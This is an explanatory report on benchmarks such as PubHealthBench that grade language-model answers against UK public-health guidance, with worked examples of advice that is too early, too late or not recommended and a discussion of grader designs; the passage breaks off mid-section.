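# Scoring language-model answers against national public-health guidance: advice that is too early, too late or not recommended

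## What is being tested, and how does official guidance become a test?

National health agencies publish guidance on who should receive which health measure and when, and many people now ask chatbots questions that it covers. A parent in England whose child has had diarrhoea may ask how long the child should stay off school. The right answer is until two days after the diarrhoea and vomiting have stopped, according to the UK government's guide for school and nursery staff, *Public health exclusion periods in children and young people's settings* (updated in May 2026).

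Under that rule, the period starts at the last symptom, not the first, and the family needs neither a test nor a doctor's letter. A chatbot that answers "24 hours" sends the child back too early, and one that answers "a week" keeps the child at home days longer than the guidance requires. The rule about waiting for a health professional's clearance applies to other cases, such as a child under 6 with STEC, a toxin-producing strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. All these answers sound sensible, so scoring them requires the official text from the right country. In Australia, the period is 24 hours, or 48 for confirmed norovirus, according to *Diarrhoea or vomiting*, published by the National Health and Medical Research Council.

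*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had asked chatbots about their health in the past year, most of them looking for quick advice. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to whatever users type. The model may have learned from the current English guide, an older version, the Australian guide, or all of them.

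Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Harris, Grayson and colleagues built PubHealthBench, the first broad benchmark for British public-health guidance, at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which issues much of that guidance. They first posted their paper, *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), in May 2025 and later added an analysis of errors. It included a small manual review, in which most of the problematic answers advised an intervention too early, too late, or where the guidance does not recommend it. Whether a benchmark can catch such errors depends a good deal on where its questions come from.

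### Rules for a population

The World Health Organization (WHO) handbook for guideline development defines a guideline as any document that contains recommendations about clinical, public-health or policy interventions. A recommendation tells policy-makers, health workers or patients what to do, and implies a choice between actions with different health effects and costs. National agencies, such as UKHSA in the United Kingdom and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in the United States, write most of the guidance that matters here. UKHSA's guidance ranges from vaccine eligibility to the response to a radioactive spill.

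The guidance also has different readers. Harris and colleagues sort the documents into those for the public, for professionals, for clinicians and for several audiences. The same rule can appear in documents for different readers. The exclusion guide quoted above is for school staff, while a poster for parents, *How long should you keep your child off school*, gives "48 hours after their last episode" for diarrhoea and vomiting. Clinical guidance covers matters that few parents would ask about, such as the interval between two meningitis vaccines or how to manage a flu patient whose virus may be resistant to the drug.

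Advice of this kind differs from a doctor's decision about one patient. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same agency, describes public-health guidance as population-level, often precautionary, and closely tied to official recommendations that change as evidence and policy change. The two days in the school rule, for example, are largely there to protect the other children. A child who feels fine after a day may well be fine, but a school cannot examine each pupil, so it applies one rule to everybody.

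A benchmark built on such rules measures agreement with the official text rather than medical merit. An answer that a sensible doctor might defend for a particular child still counts as wrong if it departs from the guidance. PubHealthBench mainly tests whether a model knows a recommendation, whereas tests built on clinical guidelines tend to require the model to apply one to a patient. *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (2025), for example, turns guidelines from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) into realistic patient scenarios.

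In a personal blog post, PubHealthBench's lead author, Joshua Harris, gives three reasons why a language model might not know official guidance. First, guidance changes, so the current version may be scarce in a model's training text. The PubHealthBench paper reports that 31% of its multiple-choice questions come from documents that the government at least partly revised during 2024, although some revisions were minor. Second, many countries publish slightly different advice on the same topic, so a model can give a real recommendation from the wrong agency, a risk that hardly exists for mathematics questions. Third, some guidance covers events so rare, such as a particular chemical spilled in a particular way, that little else on the internet repeats it.

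### From 1,150 documents to 8,090 questions

Earlier tests in this field were small. Harris and colleagues mention one in which examiners double-marked ChatGPT's answers to 119 questions from a public-health diploma exam, and another with 23 questions. Writing thousands of questions by hand is slow, and the guidance may change before the work is finished. The UKHSA team therefore automated nearly all of the process, partly so they could rerun it on newer documents.

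The PubHealthBench team first collected 1,150 guidance documents from the UK government website, gov.uk. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that reuses PubHealthBench, gives the collection date as 8 January 2025, which matches the date in the benchmark's own multiple-choice prompt. Web pages were easy to convert into plain text with marked headings. PDF files were harder, so the team gave each page to GPT-4o-mini, a model that can read images, together with the raw text and the headings from earlier pages. Some content was still lost, particularly from infographics, which matters when a schedule or flow chart contains the rule.

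Next they split the documents at their headings into 20,488 sections. They kept the chain of headings above each section because, without it, a reader of a paragraph headed "Exclusion period" could not tell which disease it was about.

Most of a guidance document is background, contact details and descriptions of how services work, rather than advice. The team therefore used a language model to find the sections that contain a public-health recommendation, and discarded the rest. They also dropped sections longer than about 2,000 words, which left 7,946, or just under two fifths of the total.

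Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) had already tested this kind of sorting in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*. They defined a recommendation as a clear, specific instruction, request or piece of advice that somebody could act on in a given public-health situation. They then labelled several hundred sections of UKHSA guidance by hand and checked whether models gave the same labels. The best models did so in 86 to 88% of cases. If the filter for PubHealthBench worked about as well, it misclassified roughly one section in seven or eight. A background section kept by mistake does limited harm, since later checks can catch a pointless question, but nobody reviewing the finished questions would notice that a recommendation had been dropped.

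For every remaining section, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly downloadable model from Meta, wrote two multiple-choice questions. Its instructions set out the order of work:

1. List the points in the section that matter for public health, using nothing from outside it.
2. List the context that a question would have to contain.
3. Write a question that somebody could answer from this section alone.
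4. Write seven options, the correct one first and then six that are wrong but plausible even to an expert.
5. Do the same for a second question.

The second step matters most for questions about time. The question has to name the disease, the group of people, the place and any period the guidance specifies, because whoever answers it will not have the document open. The model writing the questions also saw the sections on either side, which it could use for context and for inventing wrong options but not as the subject of the question. In this report, a question's "guidance passage" is the section it was written from, and its "reference answer" is the option stored as correct.

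The procedure yielded 15,666 candidate questions in the right format. An older model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then looked for faulty ones: questions without enough context, options that made no sense, wrong reference answers, and supposedly wrong options that were equally correct. To see whether a model could do this, the team had two experts label 150 questions from an early and much worse version of the process. Even the experts found it hard to judge whether a question was valid. They gave the same label to 81% of the questions, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Kappa was this low because most of the questions were valid, and two people who say "valid" nearly every time will often agree by chance.

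On that early set, the filter flagged 44% of the questions and would have cut the share of faulty ones from about 16% to about 8%. The team accepted losing many good questions because a model can always write more. By the final version, better instructions and a newer question-writing model had reduced the share flagged to about 8% of the candidates, leaving 14,440 questions.

To produce the published benchmark, the team also removed questions on guidance that the government had since withdrawn, and cut some of the questions from PDF files, which were longer and would otherwise have let a few topics dominate. The agency kept about 4,000 unused questions private as a possible reserve. A reserve is useful because later models may train on the public questions, and a high score may then reflect memory of the test. The public version has 8,090 questions from 687 documents, in ten topic areas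 that include immunisation, food safety, radiation, and extreme weather. The main results for models use 7,929 of these questions.

### Checking the questions, and the people who took the test

Experts at the agency then read a random sample of 800 questions, about a tenth of the total. They reviewed the first 150 in pairs and settled disagreements together, which gave them a common standard. One expert from the group reviewed each of the other 650. They rated each question good, acceptable or invalid, and found about 5.5% invalid (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 7.3%).

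In most of the invalid questions, one of the six supposedly wrong options was as good as the reference answer. A person who knows the guidance perfectly would pick the reference answer to such a question about half the time, and so would lose about half of the 5.5 percentage points. Harris and colleagues therefore put the best score anyone could expect at roughly 97%. The models' results are consistent with this, since on average they gave the reference answer to 60% of the invalid questions, far more than the one in seven expected from blind guessing.

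The confidence interval covers only the sampling error from using a sample of 800. It does not cover the possibility that other experts would have judged acceptability differently. That possibility deserves some weight after a kappa of 0.39 on the earlier set, even though the reviewers had since agreed on a protocol. Questions could also count as acceptable with some context missing, or with a reference answer that was the best of the seven options but lacked a detail or nuance of the guidance. That standard is fairly generous, but reasonable for a multiple-choice test.

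For a human comparison, the team had five staff members, none of them trained public-health specialists, answer 600 of the reviewed questions between them. They could use search engines and any public guidance they found, but no chatbot or other AI tool, and were advised to spend no more than about two minutes on each question. They scored 88%.

The human score represents a member of the public looking something up in a hurry, as people did before chatbots. Harris and colleagues note that UKHSA's own specialists, who answer such queries without a time limit, would do considerably better. The five test takers worked for a health agency, so they may have found their way around gov.uk faster than most people. They also had an advantage over the models because they could search, whereas the team deliberately tested the models without search. The models had a different advantage, since they had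 been trained on a large share of the internet, quite possibly including the guidance itself. The 600 questions included the invalid ones, so the human score has the same ceiling of about 97%.

### Taking the options away

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, because a program only has to compare one letter with another, but the format gives the model a lot of help. The right answer is among the options, so the model can recognise it or rule out the others, whereas nobody who asks a chatbot about a sick child supplies seven possible answers. Feldman and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues that measured the effect of providing options. Models lost 39.4% of their accuracy on average when they had to answer without options, compared with 22.3% for humans. Models also did somewhat better than chance when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

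Multiple-choice questions about timing can also hide a model's tendency to add unnecessary delays. Suppose a question asks how long the child with diarrhoea should wait before going back, and offers 12 hours, 24 hours, 48 hours and so on. A model that picks 48 hours gets full marks. Asked openly, the same model might write "48 hours, and then a negative stool test before going back", which adds a wait that the guidance does not require. A multiple-choice question can reveal this tendency only if its author thought to include the extra condition as a wrong option.

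Harris and colleagues therefore made a second version of the test from 760 of the reviewed questions. They kept the wording of the questions but removed the options, so the model writes a free-text answer of any length. The correct option from the first version serves as the reference answer, which only the grader sees.

Someone or something has to read those answers. The grader can be a person, but 760 answers from each of 24 models come to more than 18,000 texts, and every new model adds to the pile. Counting the words that an answer shares with the reference answer is quick but misleading: "stay at home for 24 hours" and "stay at home for 48 hours" are identical except for the one thing that matters. PubHealthBench uses a model grader, a second language model that receives the official text along with the answer and decides whether they agree. It can do this because every question leads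 back to a known passage. (*Medmarks* keeps both versions of the test, with a model grader for the free-text one.)

The expert review does not fully carry over to this second version, because the reviewers judged multiple-choice questions and removing the options changes which faults matter. A question that was invalid because two options were equally good may be fair as an open question. Removing the options can also make a fault more serious. One published example asks how long heightened surveillance should last after everyone affected by a scabies outbreak in a care home has completed treatment. The guidance sets the period at 12 weeks, but counts them from the day the last known case developed symptoms, which comes before the end of treatment. With seven options this would hardly matter, since a reader looks for the one with 12 weeks in it. Without them, the wording could lead the model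 to count from the wrong day, and a careful answer has to correct the question before answering it.

Reference answers have a similar problem in the free-text version. An option that needed only to be the best of seven now has to serve as the standard for a correct reply, even if reviewers passed it as acceptable despite a missing detail. The grader also has the guidance passage, which partly makes up for this. There is no human score for the free-text version, because the five test takers chose from listed options. Their 88% therefore can't be compared with scores on open answers, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that people would score lower on those too.

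### What the questions leave out

Every question in PubHealthBench has its answer in a single passage. The question-writing model was instructed to write them that way, because grading would be much harder otherwise. Real situations can require more than one passage. For example, a pupil with yersiniosis, a bacterial gut infection, might have a weekend job in a café. The school guide covers the return to class, while a separate text for the public, UKHSA's *stomach bugs a brief guide to their causes and treatment* (2026), advises against preparing food for others until at least 48 hours after the last symptoms. A good answer for this pupil combines the two. A model could correctly answer a question on each passage but fail to combine them, and the benchmark would not detect that failure.

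The questions also name their source. The prompt states that the question concerns UKHSA guidance, and the published examples begin with "According to UKHSA guidance". The model needs this information because "24 hours" is the right answer in one country and the wrong one in another. In ordinary use, however, the parent in England does not mention UKHSA and may never have heard of it, so the chatbot has to infer which country's guidance applies, perhaps only from the spelling of "diarrhoea". A model that tends to give American advice is therefore less likely to do so in this test than in a real conversation. A test by the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, instead used more than 22,000 generated questions based on gov.uk pages and phrased as a citizen might ask them, such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?"

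The multiple-choice prompt specifies that answers should be based on guidance available on 8 January 2025, but the free-text prompt gives no date. A model trained on a later revision might therefore give the newer rule and lose the mark. It is hard to say how often this happened. It cannot have happened much with models trained before 2025, but the problem grows with every year the question set remains in use.

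Harris and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The documents are in English and mostly concern England, so the results may not carry over to other languages or health systems. The questions include no pictures, such as a photograph of a rash, and none covers a topic close to public health but outside the official guidance. The models had no search tool, although many chatbots now have one. Feldman and colleagues later gave models access to the guidance to see how much that helps.

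Every question is a single turn, in which the model gets one message and sends one reply. Some newer work tests longer exchanges. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), for example, draws on 4,792 clinical guidelines and checks whether a model keeps to them over several turns. For the parent with the sick child, a second turn could matter a great deal. The two-day rule holds in general, but it is the wrong rule for a four-year-old with STEC, and the parent's first message may give neither the child's age nor the infection. A chatbot would be right to ask about both before answering, but in PubHealthBench that reply would most likely count as wrong.

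## When is advice too early, too late or not recommended?

Harris and colleagues found mostly advice that was too early, too late or not recommended when they manually reviewed a sample of wrong answers from a single model, o1. This OpenAI model from 2024 scored highest of the 24 models on the free-text questions. Another language model had already sorted the wrong answers by type of error, and the team drew its sample from those marked as contradicting the guidance.

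The paper doesn't report how many answers the team read or how many fell into each group, so readers can't calculate a rate. The sample came only from contradictions, so it would also have missed answers whose only fault was leaving something out. The paper groups its published examples under headings such as "Suggests Additional Intervention", but it gives no rule for choosing between them, and at least one example fits two.

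### The parts of a recommendation

Advice can only be early or late relative to a date, and guidance rarely contains dates. It usually contains periods, counted from some event, for particular people and a particular action. A grader can compare an answer with a recommendation more reliably after splitting the recommendation into eight fields:

- **Population:** the people to whom it applies.
- **Starting event:** the event from which the time runs, such as exposure, the first symptom or a birthday.
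- **Action:** what somebody should do.
- **Earliest start:** the first moment at which the action is appropriate.
- **Latest start:** the last such moment.
- **Minimum interval:** the shortest permitted gap since an earlier dose or step.
- **End:** when the action may or must stop.
- **Status:** whether the guidance recommends the action, advises against it or does not mention it.

In the English school rule on diarrhoea, the population is pupils with diarrhoea or vomiting, the action is staying at home, and the end is two days after the last episode. Another bout on the second day restarts the count.

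The time window runs from the earliest start to the latest start. If there is also a minimum interval, the window opens at the earliest start or at the end of that interval, whichever is later. Suppose a vaccine is due from a child's twelfth birthday, but no sooner than six months after an earlier dose. A child who had the earlier dose two months before the birthday has to wait until four months after the birthday.

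Once the grader has converted both the guidance and the answer into dates, each label follows from one comparison.

| Label | What the comparison shows | Broader class |
|---|---|---|
| Start too early | The answer starts the action before the window opens | Too early |
| End too early | The answer stops the action before the guidance allows | Too early |
| Start too late | The answer starts the action after the window closes, or after a wait that the guidance does not require | Too late |
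| End too late | The answer continues the action past the end set by the guidance | Too late |
| Omitted | The guidance requires the action in this situation and the answer leaves it out | Omission |
| Added | The answer advises an action that the guidance does not include | Not recommended |
| Reversed | The answer advises what the guidance advises against, or tells people to stop or avoid what it recommends | Not recommended |

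"Too early" and "too late" each cover both starting and stopping an action, because the end of one action is often the start of another. For example, advice to send a child back to school after 24 hours would end the absence too early and start attendance too early, so it gets the same label whichever way the grader reads it.

"End too late" needs more care because some periods are only minimums. A cook who stays out of the kitchen for three days after a stomach bug has followed UKHSA's advice to wait at least 48 hours. It is still wrong to answer that three days are *required*, because the guidance does not require the extra day.

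One mistake can also receive two labels. In the answer "48 hours, and then a negative stool test", the test is not recommended, and waiting for its result makes the return too late. The grader has to label the test first and then recalculate the return date. Otherwise, it will pass the answer because "48 hours" is correct.

### Two drugs, three labels

One published question was about when to give the MenACWY vaccine, which protects against four groups of meningococcal bacteria, to people who had received the older MenC vaccine at age 10 or over. o1 answered that MenACWY should ordinarily come at least 12 months after MenC, or at least four weeks after for somebody at immediate risk. Under the guidance, people with this vaccination history should be offered MenACWY at the recommended age, and any interval after MenC is acceptable. Harris and colleagues labelled the answer as starting the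 intervention later than recommended.

The minimum interval here is zero, but o1 gave 12 months. This error would delay the vaccine only for people who had MenC less than 12 months before reaching the recommended age. For example, someone who had MenC three months before that age would wait an unnecessary nine months.

If a question asks for the general rule, the answer is wrong whoever asks. This is one advantage of asking for the rule itself, because a test built from patient scenarios would catch the mistake only if a scenario's dates happened to fall inside those 12 months.

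The guidance does not require the four-week wait for people at immediate risk either, so both halves of the answer are too late. The answer looks more reliable than it is because real vaccine guidance often has exceptions of this kind, and because o1 attributed the answer to a named chapter of the Green Book, the UK's official immunisation handbook.

Another question asked what to do if resistance is suspected in a patient taking zanamivir, an antiviral drug for influenza, and what additional step the guidance recommends. o1 advised stopping zanamivir, switching to another antiviral and sending a specimen for testing. The guidance is to continue zanamivir, arrange urgent resistance testing and seek advice from local infection specialists. Several mutations that make the virus resistant to zanamivir also make it resistant, or less susceptible, to oseltamivir, another flu drug. Switching may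 therefore replace a drug that still works with one that doesn't.

Harris and colleagues gave this answer the heading "Suggests Additional Intervention". The heading fits the switch to another drug, which is not in the passage, but it misses the more serious problem: o1 told clinicians to stop a treatment that the guidance tells them to continue. Labelling each action separately brings this out:

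- Stopping zanamivir is reversed.
- Switching to another antiviral is added.
- Testing is correct, although o1 left out that it is urgent.
- Specialist advice is missing, but the question asked for only one additional step, so it would be harsh to count this as an omission.

"Reversed" is a more accurate label for the stopped treatment than "end too early", though a grader might also choose the latter because the patient stops taking the drug before the guidance allows. "End too early" would fit an answer that recommended the right treatment for too short a time, such as three days when the guidance was five. o1 advised stopping when the instruction was to continue, and changing the date would not correct that advice.

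### Counting from the right day

Scabies, an infestation of the skin by mites, spreads easily in care homes. When asked about surveillance after an outbreak, o1 answered four weeks from the end of treatment, whereas the guidance sets 12 weeks from the last known case's first symptoms. The answer is hard to label because the two periods start from different events. Harris and colleagues labelled it as ending the intervention earlier than recommended.

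The label "too early" is right for most outbreaks, but subtracting four weeks from 12 is the wrong way to reach it, because the two periods start on different days. The four weeks in o1's answer start when treatment ends, while the 12 weeks in UKHSA's May 2024 guidance start when symptoms begin in the last known case. Suppose those symptoms begin on day 0. The guidance calls for two treatments, seven days apart, for cases and their contacts. If the home gives the first on day 7, treatment ends on day 14. The four weeks in o1's answer would then end on day 42, and the guidance's surveillance period on day 84. Subtraction gives a gap of 56 days, but the answer actually stops surveillance 42 days too early.

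The same outbreak shows what happens when an answer has the right number but counts from the wrong event, or the reverse.

| Answer | Surveillance ends | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks after treatment ends (o1) | Day 42 | End too early, by 42 days |
| 4 weeks after the last onset | Day 28 | End too early, by 56 days |
| 10 weeks after treatment ends | Day 84 | Correct for this outbreak |
| 12 weeks after treatment ends | Day 98 | End too late, by 14 days |
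| 12 weeks after the last onset | Day 84 | Correct |

A grader that checks only for "12 weeks" would pass the answer that ends on day 98 and fail the one that gives 10 weeks after treatment. A model that follows the question's wording, counts from the end of treatment and answers "12 weeks" has probably learned the rule. Failing it for the two extra weeks would be rather unfair, but its answer is still not what the guidance recommends.

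The label for o1's answer can also change depending on when treatment ends. Four weeks after treatment falls before day 84 only if treatment ends before day 56. If the home does not finish until day 60, o1's period ends on day 88, which is four days too late. That would be a slow response, but UKHSA describes scabies as hard to recognise and mass treatment as hard to coordinate. "Too early" is therefore the right label for a typical outbreak, but it assumes that treatment ends before day 56, which neither the question nor the answer states.

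The starting event can also change. If another resident develops symptoms on day 40, that resident becomes the last known case and surveillance runs until day 124. The period has to be so long because symptoms usually take three to six weeks to appear in somebody who has not had scabies before. A person infested on day 14, as treatment ends, might not start itching until day 56, two weeks after surveillance would have ended under o1's advice.

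Official bodies also count the 12 weeks from different events. Ireland's Health Protection Surveillance Centre (HPSC), like UKHSA, counts from when the last case's symptoms began. Powys County Council, in Wales, counts from when the last case was treated. A model that had learned the Powys version would answer a question about UKHSA guidance with the right number of weeks but the wrong starting point.

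The action field needs the same care, because measures in the same outbreak end at different times. In UKHSA's May 2024 text, affected staff may return to work after their first 24-hour treatment dose, but notices to visitors stay up until mass treatment is complete. For reporting purposes, an outbreak can be considered over once all cases and contacts have had the full course, although surveillance continues for weeks afterwards. The answer "the outbreak is over when treatment is complete" could therefore be correct for reporting but not for surveillance, so a grader has to know which one the question was about.

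### How vaccination software solves the problem

Health agencies have already turned such timing rules into logic a computer can apply. Vaccination registries and medical-record systems in the United States must automatically decide whether a past dose counts and when the next one is due. CDC's *Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi)* (2024) sets out the logic in 151 pages. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises CDC, writes the underlying recommendations in ordinary clinical prose. According to CDC's project website, software teams mostly translated that prose on their own, and their systems often produced different results, which did not always match what clinical experts expected.

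CDSi can attach five ages to each dose in a series. The minimum age is the earliest at which a patient may have the vaccine, and the maximum age is the latest. The two recommended ages fall between these limits. The earliest recommended age is the preferred one, and the patient is overdue after the latest recommended age. The absolute minimum age can be slightly below the minimum age to allow a grace period, so a clinic that vaccinates a few days early need not repeat the dose.

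Take a baby born on 10 January and a vaccine with a minimum age of two months and a grace period of four days. The software compares the date of the dose with each limit:

1. Before 6 March, the baby was "too young". The dose does not count and the clinic has to repeat it.
2. From 6 to 9 March, the dose counts because of the grace period.
3. From 10 March until the maximum age, the dose counts without qualification.
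4. From the maximum age onwards, the patient was "too old". The dose is not valid, but nobody needs to repeat it.

The software checks gaps between doses in much the same way, except that it labels a gap that is too short "too soon" and sets no upper limit, so a dose that comes years late can still count. It can measure a gap from the previous dose, a particular earlier dose, the latest dose of a named vaccine, or another event, such as the start of a pregnancy for the whooping cough vaccine. Some doses must meet two minimum gaps. The third dose of hepatitis B vaccine, for example, has one after the second dose and another after the first.

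CDSi applies the grace period when it decides whether a past dose counts, but not when it forecasts the next one. For a forecast, it takes the latest of the dates set by the minimum age, the minimum intervals and a few other constraints, such as the start of the flu season. A chatbot's advice is also about a future dose, so a grader should hold it to the stricter forecasting limit. If a chatbot tells the baby's parents to book for 7 March, the advice is too early, even though a dose given that day would count.

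The specification also distinguishes the latest recommended age from the maximum age. A patient who has passed the latest recommended age is overdue but should still have the vaccine, unless they have also passed the maximum age. A grader that stored only one "latest start" might accept an answer that wrongly rules out the vaccine for an overdue patient.

The software also uses several statuses for "not recommended". One covers patients with a contraindication, a condition that makes a serious reaction much more likely. Others cover patients who are already immune, are too old, or need nothing more at present because of the vaccines they have had. The software forecasts no dose in any of these cases, but only a contraindication makes vaccination inadvisable for safety reasons. This resembles the distinction between "advised against" and "not included".

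A grader needs rules for calculating dates. In CDSi, six months after 31 March is 1 October, because there is no 31 September. The difference between weeks and months matters more, since twelve weeks are 84 days and three calendar months are 89 to 92. A model that answered "three months after the last onset" to the scabies question would end surveillance five to eight days late. Most people would accept that answer, but it would fail a strict comparison of dates, so the grader also needs a stated tolerance. A reasonable tolerance would be a few days for a 12-week surveillance period and none for a 24-hour treatment.

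The specification keeps its logic separate from the ages and intervals, which sit in tables that CDC can update without rewriting the rules. The American Immunization Registry Association's resource page *Clinical Decision Support* offers tables based on US medical societies' recommendations for the 2026–27 respiratory season. Users run these tables with CDC's existing logic. A benchmark could likewise cover different countries with one set of comparisons and a separate table of values for each country.

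CDSi is a limited model for grading, though. It leaves out recommendations for outbreaks and decisions that a doctor and patient should make together, so it doesn't help with the scabies case. It also starts with dates of birth and vaccination records already in a database, whereas a grader has to extract dates from a paragraph of prose, and sometimes the guidance contains none.

### When the guidance gives no date

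A rule to treat "as soon as possible" sets no latest start time that a program could compare with an answer. The May 2024 text of UKHSA's scabies guidance asked homes to treat all cases and contacts at the same time, and its flow chart had staff assess everybody in the setting before treating the first case. In April 2025, according to the update history of *Scabies* (2024), UKHSA clarified that people diagnosed with scabies should be treated as soon as possible, without waiting for mass treatment in the setting.

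That clarification still sets no deadline, but it does specify something patients should not have to wait for. Under the revised text, "treat the resident together with everyone else next week" is too late, and "treat the resident today" is fine. "Treat the resident this week" could be fine or too late, depending on what was possible in that home, so a grader should record it as unclear.

The May 2024 text has a similar but softer limit. Specialist dermatology services may be able to help with a diagnosis, but asking them should not significantly delay treatment. An answer that suggests calling a dermatologist is consistent with this, but probably not if it makes treatment conditional on the reply, which could take weeks.

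Grading is also difficult when one passage gives different timings for different circumstances. UKHSA advises that residents ideally not move from an affected home to another setting until after their first 24-hour treatment dose, but allows earlier transfers if the two settings agree on precautions. A grader should treat these as two recommendations for different residents and compare the answer with the one that fits the question. If the question does not mention precautions, "wait until the first dose is complete" is correct. "Never transfer anyone sooner" is too strict and could delay a necessary hospital admission.

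The rule that applies to a patient can also change while the patient waits. CDSi gives the example of a child who is behind on the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, and gets a first dose at 11 months and one week. Under the rules for that age, the next dose is due in four weeks. By then the child has turned one, and different rules make the dose due eight weeks after the first. Software that considered only the child's current age would recommend the second dose four weeks too early, so CDSi checks whether each recommendation will still hold on the date it proposes. A chatbot that answered "four weeks" would be using a real rule that will no longer apply to the child on that date.

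Advice is hardest to classify when the guidance doesn't address the point in question. In CDSi, the meaning of a blank field depends on the field. If a minimum or maximum age is blank, the software applies no limit, filling in dates too remote to exclude any patient (1900 and 2999). If no shorter interval is listed as an exception, the software allows no exception. Both rules also apply to advice in prose. A model's advice is too late if it invents a waiting period that the guidance doesn't mention, and may be too early if it invents an exception.

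A passage that does not mention an action is less conclusive, because it is only a small part of the guidance. For example, a model might answer the scabies question correctly and add that itching can continue for up to six weeks after treatment. The surveillance passage does not mention this, but another section of the same document does. It is fair to label an action "added" only after searching the other guidance. Even then, the label means that the guidance does not include the action, which is a less serious criticism than saying that the guidance advises against it.

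The search can also return conflicting passages. The summary of UKHSA's May 2024 document tells homes to consider isolating residents during an outbreak. Later, the document describes isolation as "not usually warranted" for ordinary scabies and does not recommend it for crusted scabies, a severe form with far more mites. A grader that has only the summary would probably accept a model's advice to isolate residents. A grader that has only the section on crusted scabies would call that advice reversed, and one that has only the surveillance passage would call it added.

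## How does a grader compare a free-text answer with a guidance passage?

The text a grader receives matters as much as its instructions, as the conflicting scabies passages show. UKHSA staff have published two ways to set up a grader for public-health questions. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, covers all kinds of health conversations and grades them against criteria that doctors wrote. None of these designs distinguishes advice that is too early from advice that is too late, but other published work describes most of what such a design would need.

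### One verdict on the whole answer

PubHealthBench uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as its main grader. For each answer, the grader receives the question, the reference answer and six passages of guidance. One is the passage the question is based on, and the other five come from a search of the whole collection, which ranks passages by how closely their wording and meaning match the question.

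Harris and colleagues prompt the grader to mark an answer correct only if it agrees with the reference answer, leaves out no key detail, and adds only details that appear in the supplied passages. The grader writes out its reasoning and then returns "true" or "false", and only this verdict affects the score.

An answer fails if it adds advice that none of the six passages mentions, even if the advice is sensible. For example, if a model tells the parent of the child with diarrhoea "48 hours, and plenty to drink", the answer fails unless one of the passages mentions drinking. The team supplied the five extra passages so that fewer sensible answers would fail this way, because a good answer may well draw on other parts of the guidance.

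The rule on omissions leaves more to the grader's judgment, since the prompt does not define a "key detail" or mention timing. A grader could treat "after the last episode" in the school rule as a key detail or as just wording. The phrase matters because a parent who counts from the first episode will send the child back too soon.

To see what had gone wrong in the failed answers, the team had Llama-3.3-70B, the model that wrote the questions, sort the errors into three types:

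- The answer adds information that is not in the guidance, without contradicting it.
- The answer omits points that the guidance requires.
- The answer contradicts or misstates the guidance.

Most timing errors would count as contradictions, whether the advice was too early or too late. Some could also count as additions. An answer that says "48 hours, and then a negative stool test" could fairly be labelled "adds", but that label doesn't record the delay while the family waits for a result.

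### Four criteria and a single passage

Feldman and colleagues replaced the single verdict with four separate pass-or-fail verdicts. Their grader is GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Criterion | What the answer has to do |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Add no claim, advice or information that is absent from the guidance supplied |
| Completeness | Include every key point of the guidance needed to answer the question in full |
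| Factual consistency | Be accurate, and keep the intended meaning, wherever it deals with the guidance |
| Clarity | Make its main point clearly, in focused and grammatical language |

Scoring completeness and faithfulness separately distinguishes some errors that PubHealthBench combines in a single verdict. For example, the answer "48 hours, and then a negative stool test" is complete but not faithful, while "keep the child at home until they are better" is incomplete but adds little to the guidance.

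The team designed the criteria not to overlap, but a wrong time seems to violate several of them at once. The claim "24 hours" is absent from the English guidance, misstates the rule and omits the correct period. Factual consistency is the criterion closest to timing, but the grader agreed least with human reviewers on it, so Feldman and colleagues concentrated on faithfulness and completeness in the rest of their analysis.

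This grader receives only one passage of guidance, along with the question, the reference answer and instructions for each criterion. The models that wrote the answers each received up to 15 passages from a search. A model could copy a correct recommendation from one of those passages and still fail on faithfulness because the grader did not have that passage. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the criterion measures faithfulness to the evidence provided rather than to all the guidance. A low pass rate therefore shows that models go beyond the passage, but does not show that they invent advice.

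### Points for and against

HealthBench grades answers against criteria written by doctors, not against a guidance passage. The doctors write a list of criteria for each conversation and give each one between −10 and +10 points, positive for content that a good answer should have and negative for content that it should avoid. A model grader then decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. An answer meets a negative criterion if it commits the fault described.

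*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the scoring as a short program, which amounts to this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

The negative points can lower the numerator but don't count toward the denominator, so a perfect answer scores 1 no matter how many faults the doctors listed.

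*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results. The median number of criteria per overview was 12, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

The same study repeated HealthBench's comparison of its grader, GPT-4.1, with 60,896 physician grades. It measured agreement by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 that Arora and colleagues had reported.

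That is respectable agreement, but the check covered only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. Doctors wrote the other criteria for particular conversations, and these made up 85% of the criteria in the study of Google's overviews. A rule about the gap between two vaccines would almost certainly be one of these conversation-specific criteria, so 0.707 is weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 grades timing.

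*GAPS* (2025) points out that HealthBench's criteria also have no formal link to official guidance. A doctor may write a criterion such as "stay at home for 24 hours" from memory or local practice, and nothing in the method would show that the English rule is 48 hours. *GAPS* instead generates positive and negative criteria automatically from guidelines, so each one has a source.

### The MenACWY answer under each design

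The guidance is to offer MenACWY at the recommended age, no matter how recently the person had a MenC dose, but o1 added a wait of 12 months, or four weeks for someone at immediate risk.

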